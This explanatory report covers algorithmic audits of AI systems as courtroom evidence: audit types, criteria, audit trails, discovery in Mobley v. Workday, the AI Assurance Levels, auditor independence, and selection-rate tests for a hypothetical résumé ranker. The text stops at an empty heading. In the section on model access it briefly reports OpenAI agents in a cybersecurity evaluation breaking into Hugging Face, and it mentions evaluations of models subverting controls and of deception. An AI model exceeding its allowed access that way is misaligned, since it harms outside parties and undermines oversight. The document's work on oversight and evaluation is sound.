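# Algorithmic audits as evidence: what auditors test and how their records affect liability

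## What an algorithmic audit is and why its records matter in court

An algorithmic audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system against criteria fixed beforehand, ending in a documented conclusion. Organisations use AI systems to rank job applicants, assess borrowers and draft medical notes. Auditors check whether these systems treat groups of people fairly, withstand misuse and comply with the law. Some of the method comes from financial auditing. The auditor keeps notes and writes a report, and between audits the people who run the system log its behaviour and their own decisions. If the system harms someone who then sues, all of these records can become evidence.

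People use the word "audit" loosely. The German Marshall Fund, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, finds that it has no settled meaning. Lawmakers who call for an audit may mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, uses the term in *Algorithmic audit* for anything from checking governance documents to testing outputs or inspecting a system's inner workings. The stricter definition comes from quality management. The international standard ISO 9000:2015, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the criteria.

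In an invented case, an employer begins using version 2.1 of a vendor's résumé-ranking tool on job applicants in January. The vendor is the organisation that builds or sells the AI system (EU law calls it the provider or manufacturer). The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its own applicants, customers or patients. In June the vendor ships version 2.2. A rejected applicant complains in September and later sues. By then the people involved will remember the spring and summer differently, if at all, and both sides will look for documents.

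### Audits, benchmarks, impact assessments and monitoring

In a benchmark evaluation, engineers measure a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks and report the scores. The vendor in the example might publish how often its tool and experienced recruiters prefer the same résumé. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't show whether the tool is good enough, because nobody has said what figure would be acceptable or whether the tool should aim to agree with recruiters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. It describes an audit as drawing on such work to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

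An audit needs criteria more specific than "the tool is fair". In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose that each criterion be a condition that an auditor can verify and judge unambiguously from the evidence. They wrote such criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. One criterion is that someone at the audited organisation is accountable for the risk that the tool affects groups unequally. An auditor can decide whether the organisation meets it by asking for the responsible committee's charter and checking whether its members have any influence over changes to the product. Fixing the criteria beforehand matters because an auditor who chooses them after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system passes.

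An impact assessment starts from the wider question of whom a system could hurt and how. Its output is open-ended, as Lam and colleagues point out, and is often a prioritised list of risks, whereas an audit has to produce a finding that others can act on. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, separates assessments made before a system goes into use from studies of its effects afterwards. Usage varies here too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* uses "auditing" to mean listing failure scenarios for the people who might get hurt and working out how to monitor for them. On the stricter definition, that is an impact assessment with monitoring added. The label will not matter much to a court. If the employer wrote in January that the tool might mark down people with career gaps, that sentence is evidence that the employer had thought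 of the risk.

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with thresholds that trigger a response. It is valuable because audits go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They are writing about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which developers alter constantly. A résumé ranker may go unchanged for months, but the June update still makes its audit out of date. Even a thorough audit of version 2.1 does not cover version 2.2, and unless somebody measured the new version, the employer has only the vendor's word that the old conclusion still holds.

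### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself, or has others do so on its behalf, for its own purposes. In a customer-commissioned audit, a buyer examines its supplier or hires someone to do so. For example, an employer might send a consultant to test a vendor's tool before signing the contract. ISO 9000:2015 calls these two types "first-party" and "second-party" audits. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the vendor nor the deployer.

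*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing an audit system for AI, reserves the term "external oversight" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the organisation under examination. A consultant whom a company pays to audit it might call the work a third-party audit but would still not meet that definition. Lam and colleagues, by contrast, accept that the audited organisation may pay the fee, as companies pay their financial auditors, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

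According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. That distrust is reasonable when judging whether a system works, though an audit's reliability also depends heavily on the auditor's access and evidence, which together set its assurance level. In a lawsuit, however, an internal audit can be more useful than an outside study because it goes to the organisation's own staff, which makes it strong evidence of what the organisation knew. An academic study may be better research but prove very little about the company's knowledge if nobody there read it.

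### Report, working papers and audit trail

In the audit report, the auditor sets out the audit's scope, criteria, methods, findings and limits. Lam and colleagues recommend that it show at least whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. They also recommend publishing it after the audited organisation has had a chance to correct factual errors. Such a report is a summary and leaves out a good deal.

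The working papers hold the rest of the record, such as test plans, calculations, interview notes and disagreements between colleagues. AI auditors have no agreed practice for keeping these papers, but financial auditors do. *AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, requires papers that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what it found, and who did and reviewed the work. The auditor must also keep information that contradicts the final conclusion on significant issues, and must retain the whole file for seven years. The standard does not bind anyone who audits a résumé ranker, but it shows what a claimant's lawyer would hope to find. If an auditor of version 2.1 saw a worrying result on one subset of résumés, judged it a fluke of small numbers and left it out of the report, the lawyer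 could find it in the working papers.

An audit trail is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record of what a system did, what people changed, and who approved it. It is kept continuously, whether or not an audit takes place. The idea is an old one in computer security. NIST's *audit trail*, a US government glossary entry, defines it as a chronological record from which investigators can reconstruct events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the idea by putting approvals, waivers and the reasons for them in the same record as the technical events. According to the paper, model cards, the standard descriptions that developers publish with a model, capture a single moment, and the tools engineers use to track training runs often omit who approved a change and why.

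Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, what its settings were, who approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They write that in many real deployments, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

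In the résumé case, too, a complaint that arrives in September could concern a ranking by version 2.1 or version 2.2. An audit report is unlikely to settle which, because the auditor examined the tool, not this applicant's file. A log entry with a date, a version number and an applicant identifier can settle it quickly.

### The legal ideas

The kind of claim determines what the records have to prove. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The court compares what the organisation did with what a careful one would have done, which is hard while there is no agreement on what careful use of AI involves. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits help because a deployer can point to an independent assessment it relied on before any harm occurred, instead of having to piece together evidence of its care afterwards. This is a prediction about how courts will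 respond, and several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems.

Under the theory of disparate impact, a claimant can show discrimination through a practice's unequal effects, without proving intent. The theory suits claims about ranking tools because a tool has no intent. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing discrimination law under this theory, but as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the order does not affect private lawsuits.

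Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not anyone was careless. It fits a diagnostic tool that injures a patient better than it fits a ranking that keeps someone from getting a job interview. Evidence of careful testing does not by itself defeat a strict liability claim, but the test results may help show whether the product was defective.

One side also carries the burden of proof, meaning it has to persuade the court. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) contains the ordinary civil standard for employment discrimination, a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A missing record hurts whichever side needed it to meet that standard. At first this is usually the claimant, who has never seen how the tool works.

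Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other, is therefore important. It is limited by attorney-client privilege, which lets a party withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Both came up in *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in which job applicants allege that Workday's screening software is more likely to turn down people who are African American, disabled or over forty. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a ruling of May 29, 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and the testing was done for legal advice. But she ordered the company to hand over its federal workforce-demographics and contractor-compliance documents. Workday uses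 its own AI tools, so those documents bore on its "knowledge of potential demographic disparities".

Discovery has another limit, which CDF Labor Law (2026) explains in its account of the same ruling. A party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and for Workday that did not include its customers' applicant data. The applicant in the résumé case could face the same difficulty if the vendor holds the ranking logs and the employer holds the hiring decisions, because a demand to only one of them would produce only part of the evidence.

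### What it knew, when it knew, and what it did

Judge Beeler's interest in knowledge is typical. Courts use records like these to work out what the organisation knew, when it knew it, and what it did. When somebody claims that an automated tool discriminated, the California Civil Rights Council's employment rules, which took effect on October 1, 2025, make relevant any evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence". This includes the testing's quality, efficacy, recency and scope, its results, and the response to the results. The results bear on what the employer knew, the recency bears on when it knew, and the response is what it did. The rules also require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years (*Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025).

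California's rules make anti-bias testing evidence but do not require employers to test. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, also advises that testing is not required in *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, list testing among the things the rules "require", but later concede that the rules treat it as neither necessary nor sufficient. An employer with no testing to show will still have to explain why, so the headline of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* fairly describes the practical effect.

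In the résumé case, the court would first want to see what the employer asked the vendor about version 2.1 in January and what answer it got. It would then ask whether anyone told the employer about version 2.2 in June and whether anyone tested it. Once the employer received a complaint in September, it could no longer claim that nobody had raised the issue, so the emails from the following weeks may matter more than everything before them.

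A missing record can be as revealing as a bad result. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes audit evidence as a chain that runs from requirements and design choices through tests, approvals and logs to incident handling and policy changes. On this view, if an organisation detects an adverse result for some group but has no record of looking for the cause or changing anything, its system is poorly auditable even when the performance sheet is complete.

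An audit record can help or hurt an employer in court, depending on how the employer responds to the findings. Suppose the employer tests version 2.2 in July and finds that it ranks one group of applicants lower than the rest. The test report is evidence of care if the employer then stops using the tool or gets the vendor to correct it, but if the employer keeps using the tool unchanged, the report shows that it knew of a fault and ignored it. How heavily that counts depends on the law behind the claim. Declining to test can also hurt the employer, at least in California, where the absence of testing is itself relevant.

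For this reason, employers get conflicting advice. Bloomberg Government reports a recommendation to preserve documentation as proof of good faith. Maatman and colleagues, drawing on the Workday ruling, recommend running bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the company can withhold the results. A company that tests only in this way may be able to keep a bad result from the claimant, but it will have trouble using a good one in court, because a party that relies on privileged material in its own defence generally gives up the privilege.

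## Choosing the scope, the standard and the auditor

Before testing begins, an employer that commissions an audit must decide what counts as the system, which criteria apply, who the auditor is, what the auditor may see and who controls the report. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair. An accurate report about the wrong version of the system or the wrong applicants proves very little, and the other side in a lawsuit will quickly notice.

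### The system, the version and the people it affects

Brundage and colleagues warn auditors about "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a system correctly and then treats the finding as true of the whole. A vendor may run several versions of its model at once, some adjusted for particular customers, so an audit of the best-known version can miss a riskier one. Settings matter too, because two employers can use the same résumé ranker with different cut-off scores, which affect who gets an interview. In security, an auditor may find the vendor's public service well protected but never check the servers that store the model.

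Components that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, with recruiters much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor who looked only at the scores might find tiny differences between two groups, but the effect on interviews could be large if those differences push most of one group onto the second page. An audit of a ranking tool should therefore include the screen that recruiters use.

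The auditor also has to check that the version being tested is the one in use. For a résumé ranker, a version number and a copy of the settings may be enough. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of the tested model's behaviour and comparing it with the public product's signature.

The scope of an audit also includes whose applications it examines. A tool that ranks software engineers well may rank warehouse staff badly, because their résumés look different and the vendor may have trained it on few of them. An audit that examines a convenient population can miss the worst problems. The German Marshall Fund criticises the 2020 civil rights audit of Facebook partly because it covered only the United States, at a time when the company's human rights record in other countries was under heavy scrutiny.

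Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they learn more, because a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form only. This freedom can conflict with fixing the criteria beforehand. A workable compromise is to let the auditor widen the scope during the audit, recording when and why, but not change the pass marks once results start to arrive.

### What each kind of criterion lets an auditor conclude

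If the criteria come from a statute, the auditor can conclude whether the organisation met the statute's requirements on a given date. Those requirements may be limited. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish figures on a hiring tool's disparate impact, but as Lam and colleagues point out, the tool doesn't have to pass. An employer can therefore comply fully even if the figures show a large disparate impact. When the same researchers wrote audit criteria for the law, they added sections on governance and risk assessment, which it does not require, because they thought the figures alone would miss too much. An auditor who adds criteria should report them separately from the legal requirements, so that nobody reads a failure on an extra criterion as a breach of the law.

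The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency. It groups AI risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An auditor can compare a company's practices with the framework and describe the gaps, but the framework has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificate. Each organisation also decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two employers could follow the framework equally well and accept very different levels of bias.

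ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and certification bodies issue certificates under it. The auditor checks that the organisation has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. A certificate is evidence that this management system exists and conforms to the standard in the part of the business it covers. It does not show that any particular product is fair. A certified vendor could still sell a biased résumé ranker, although it would have more trouble explaining why its own reviews missed the bias.

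An auditor can also use a company's written claims as criteria and conclude that each claim is true, false or unsupported, but the company has chosen what to claim. The German Marshall Fund considers a check against a firm's own goals less rigorous than an audit against someone else's standard. It cites research by Chris Hoofnagle on the privacy assessments that US regulators require after settlements. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings over its services, including some that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

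Even so, a specific claim is better than no criterion. Facebook's outside auditors were capable and critical, and their 89-page report described "significant setbacks for civil rights". But they had no predetermined standard, so it was unclear what failing would mean. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them.

### Testing the company's claims

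In an assurance audit, the company makes a claim and supplies evidence, and the auditor tests both. In a financial audit, for example, the company prepares its accounts and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues adapt this method to AI in five steps. The auditor first learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits documents meant to satisfy each criterion. The auditor forms a preliminary view and asks for whatever is missing, then verifies the evidence, and finally publishes a report and certifies the outcome.

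Suppose the vendor claims that version 2.1 advances men and women at similar rates, and submits a spreadsheet. The auditor asks what "advances" means, since the result may change if the vendor counts interviews instead of hires. The auditor might also watch the vendor's analyst repeat the calculation, and check old messages to confirm that the test took place when the vendor says it did. These checks should expose an invented number, but it is harder to catch a vendor that calculated a true number from a flattering set of résumés, so the auditor must also judge the choice of data.

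Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the auditor checks the company's own work. They think direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is more efficient when the company has many systems and a competent internal audit team. The trade-off they describe is real, although they all worked for a firm that sells these audits and so have a commercial interest in a method that scales.

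METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, applied a similar method to a much harder claim when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe arising from its models' automation of research and development. METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review to cover the changes and published both, with an account of the differences. Keeping both versions is good practice for any auditor, because if a company amends a claim after seeing the criticism, a reader with only the final documents won't know that the original claim had a problem.

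### Outputs alone, or the model, data, staff and logs

An auditor with access only to outputs submits test cases and records the results. For a résumé ranker, the auditor could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the ranking changes. A consistent change is strong evidence of a fault, regardless of the vendor's documentation. But the auditor can't see why the ranking changes and may not know whether the employer's copy of the ranker behaves the same way.

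Each further kind of access gives the auditor different evidence. An auditor with access to the model can switch off filters or examine what drives a score. Training data may reveal where a bias came from, and records of real applicants show what happened to them. Staff can explain how decisions are made in practice, which often differs from the written policy. Logs show when a change took place and who approved it. In a lawsuit, outputs mainly show what the tool did, while staff interviews and logs are much better evidence of what the organisation knew and how it responded.

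For frontier models, the argument for examining more than outputs has become more urgent. OpenAI has let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, but outside evaluators have often tested only a nearly finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo is an evaluator asking for more access for evaluators, but the timing of the incident supports its argument, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

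Companies have fair reasons to hesitate, because an auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets, applicants' personal data or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where reviewers read sensitive files in a controlled environment and stay out of business decisions. They also want the auditor's tests kept from the company, so that it can't train its model to pass them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) relays the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

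If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. The auditor should at least record the refusal in the report. Otherwise, if the report doesn't mention the training data, a reader may assume the auditor examined it and found nothing wrong.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who has queried a model for three weeks should express less confidence than one who has spent three years inside the company. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies, each adding to the access granted at the level before.

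| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
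| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
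| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, such as by repeating a sample of the company's tests, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying, so a clean AAL-2 report is weak evidence against an allegation of fraud.

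Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

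Few employers would spend that much on checking a résumé ranker, and they don't need to. But they can copy the practice of stating the level of assurance and listing what the auditor accepted without checking.

### Current arrangements for frontier developers

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires these audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law does not cover ordinary vendors of hiring software.

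In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have one of the main standards they are supposed to audit against.

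Two of the six companies have already let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes reported that the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights.

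Even a narrow power to redact can remove much of the evidence from an audit report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can tell the two situations apart only because METR negotiated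 the right to describe them, and any auditor should ask for the same right before signing a contract.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

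OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks it plausible that OpenAI is meeting its weaker commitments under the White House agreement. Anyone relying on the results can't draw a conclusion about the whole company from a six-week review of some internal tests, however good the reviewers are.

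### When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Lam and colleagues describe "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve of them, and see little in AI auditing to prevent it. New York City bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but an audit firm that sets itself stricter rules may lose business to one that meets only the legal minimum. Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may fear losing future work or access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

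An auditor's independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because the integrity of METR's staff doesn't give it a right to continued access.

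The objection weakens a favourable report much more than an unfavourable one. A finding of a serious fault is more credible because the auditor had commercial reasons to overlook it, and a claimant's lawyer will use it. If the auditor finds nothing, the lawyer will ask who chose the firm, what else it sells to the company and whether another auditor turned the job down. An employer that expects to rely on a clean report should keep the answers on file.

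Some remedies are familiar from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, separate auditing from consulting, publish conflicts of interest and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. As a compromise, they suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. Elsewhere, firms often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A specialist with few possible clients would struggle to stay below that.

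A bigger change would be for someone else to pay. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or the businesses that buy the systems. Brundage and colleagues favour more research before anyone picks a funding model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, but they have less reason to care about harms that never lead to a claim, such as those to rejected applicants who don't know that software ranked them. A levy or public fund avoids this bias but needs a body to collect the money, choose auditors and resist pressure from the companies that contribute.

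None of these schemes would help the employer in the résumé case this year. It will probably have to pay an outside firm itself. Before the work starts, it should agree with the firm on a fixed fee and the right to publish.

### A scope statement for the résumé ranker

Suppose the employer commissions an audit of version 2.1 soon after it begins using the tool in January and expects the report in May. A usable scope statement could fit on one page.

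| Decision | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| System | The vendor's résumé ranker, version 2.1, with the employer's settings of January 15, including the page on which recruiters see the ranking |
| Use and population | Choosing whom recruiters contact among everyone who applies online for customer-support jobs in California from January 15 to April 15 |
| Criteria | (1) For sex, race and age over forty, the tool advances each group at no less than four-fifths of the rate of the most advanced group. (2) A named manager has authority to stop the tool and has reviewed its results. (3) The vendor's written claim that names do not affect the ranking is true |
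| Access | Unlimited test résumés; ranking logs; applicants' demographic data where they provided it; interviews with two recruiters, the named manager and a vendor engineer |
| Exclusions | The vendor's training data, which it declined to share; interviews and later hiring decisions; information security; other jobs and locations |
| Auditor | An outside firm with no other business with the employer or vendor in the past two years; the employer pays a fixed fee, whatever the result |
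| Assurance | Limited: the auditor tests the tool directly but accepts the vendor's description of how it trained the model |
| Report | The employer and vendor have 14 days to correct factual errors; they may redact trade secrets but not findings; the auditor may state that a redaction occurred and whether it affects a conclusion |
| Expiry | The conclusion lapses when the vendor changes the model or the employer changes its settings |

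Excluding the training data is the most damaging of these terms. If the auditor finds that the tool ranks older applicants lower, the report can show the disparity but probably not its cause, and the vendor can blame the employer's settings. The expiry clause takes effect in June, when the vendor ships version 2.2.

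## Testing data and outcomes for discrimination

By the end of April, the auditor of version 2.1 has the employer's records of all 3,400 people who have applied online for customer-support jobs in California since January 15. The auditor tests these records before calculating what share of each group the tool advanced, because errors or gaps in the data could make the results wrong.

### Checking the data

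The auditor first finds out who extracted the records, from which system, on what date and with which filters. If the employer's applicant system lists 3,520 online applications and the auditor's file has 3,400, somebody has to account for the other 120. They may be duplicates or applications from people whose résumés the tool couldn't read and whom nobody then considered.

Records are easy to extract selectively. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who worked with New York City's Local Law 144. One auditor told them that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". An auditor can reduce this risk by extracting the records personally, or by watching the employer do it and checking the totals.

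The auditor next checks whether the data represents the people the tool ranks. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that hiring tools can shut out qualified people because the data behind them does not sufficiently reflect all workers. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Her warning is about the data vendors use to build their tools, and the vendor of the résumé ranker declined to share that data. The auditor can still make sure the test data comes from this employer, these jobs and these settings.

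Combining data from several employers can reverse a result. Suppose two employers use the same tool. At the first, it advances 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 20 of 200 women (10%). At the second, it advances 80 of 200 men and 400 of 1,000 women (40% of each). In the combined data, the tool advances 23% of men and 35% of women, even though women at the first employer advance at half the men's rate. The same can happen within one company if men and women tend to apply for different vacancies, so an auditor should also compare applicants for the same vacancy.

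Labels are harder to check. A label is the recorded outcome that a vendor trains its tool to predict, such as whether a company hired the applicant or how a manager rated the person a year later. If managers underrated one group, the tool will learn to do the same, and it will look accurate when tested against those ratings. An auditor with access to the old files can ask two assessors to rate a sample again without seeing names, then compare the new ratings with the old ones for each group. In the résumé case, the auditor can only ask the vendor what the label was and record the answer. The auditor can still calculate the share of each group that the tool advances, since that doesn't depend on labels, but it won't show which applicants would have done the job well.

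A proxy is information that stands in for a protected trait. A graduation year reveals an applicant's approximate age, and an address may indicate race. Illinois now prohibits employers that use AI in employment decisions from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). To look for less obvious proxies, the auditor can remove the names from the résumés and train a simple model to guess each applicant's sex from what is left. If the model guesses much better than chance, the résumé ranker has that information too. To investigate whether the ranker uses it, the auditor can change the suspect details and rank the résumés again.

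Finally, 400 of the 3,400 applicants did not state their group. New York City's rules prohibit guessing it, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that people often inferred race and sex from names anyway. One company had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half male and half female. Even if that split were right, it would be useless because the auditor needs to know which applicants were women. Other companies collected no data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, then claimed that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. The auditor should list applicants with missing data as unknown, report how many there are and calculate how much they could change the result.

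### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool advances. In this example, the tool advances applicants by ranking them high enough to appear on the first page that recruiters see. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The figures below cover the 3,000 applicants who stated their group.

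| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 0.83 |

The four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. For these two groups, version 2.1 passes and so meets the first criterion in the scope statement. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EEOC's description of it as "merely a rule of thumb".

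The rule also works badly when a tool advances nearly everyone. If a tool advances 99% of one group and 80% of another, the impact ratio is 0.81, which passes. Yet members of the second group are twenty times as likely to be rejected (20% versus 1%).

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, New York City uses a scoring rate, the share of a group's members who score above the median for everyone in the sample. The impact ratio then compares the groups' scoring rates. This method can miss disparities because few employers set their cut-off at the median. If two groups of 1,000 people each have 500 members above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 people, 130 from the first group and 70 from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities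 across the whole range of scores, especially at the cut-offs employers use.

The choice of comparison group also affects an audit's findings. New York City compares every group with the one selected at the highest rate, which the auditor can identify only after seeing the results. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that this conflicts with the traditional method, in which the analyst chooses the protected group before looking at the data. A small group may have the highest rate by chance, which makes every other group look worse than it should. Not all auditors follow the city's definition. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the city's published audits contained at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under that definition.

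### Why two tests of the same gap disagree

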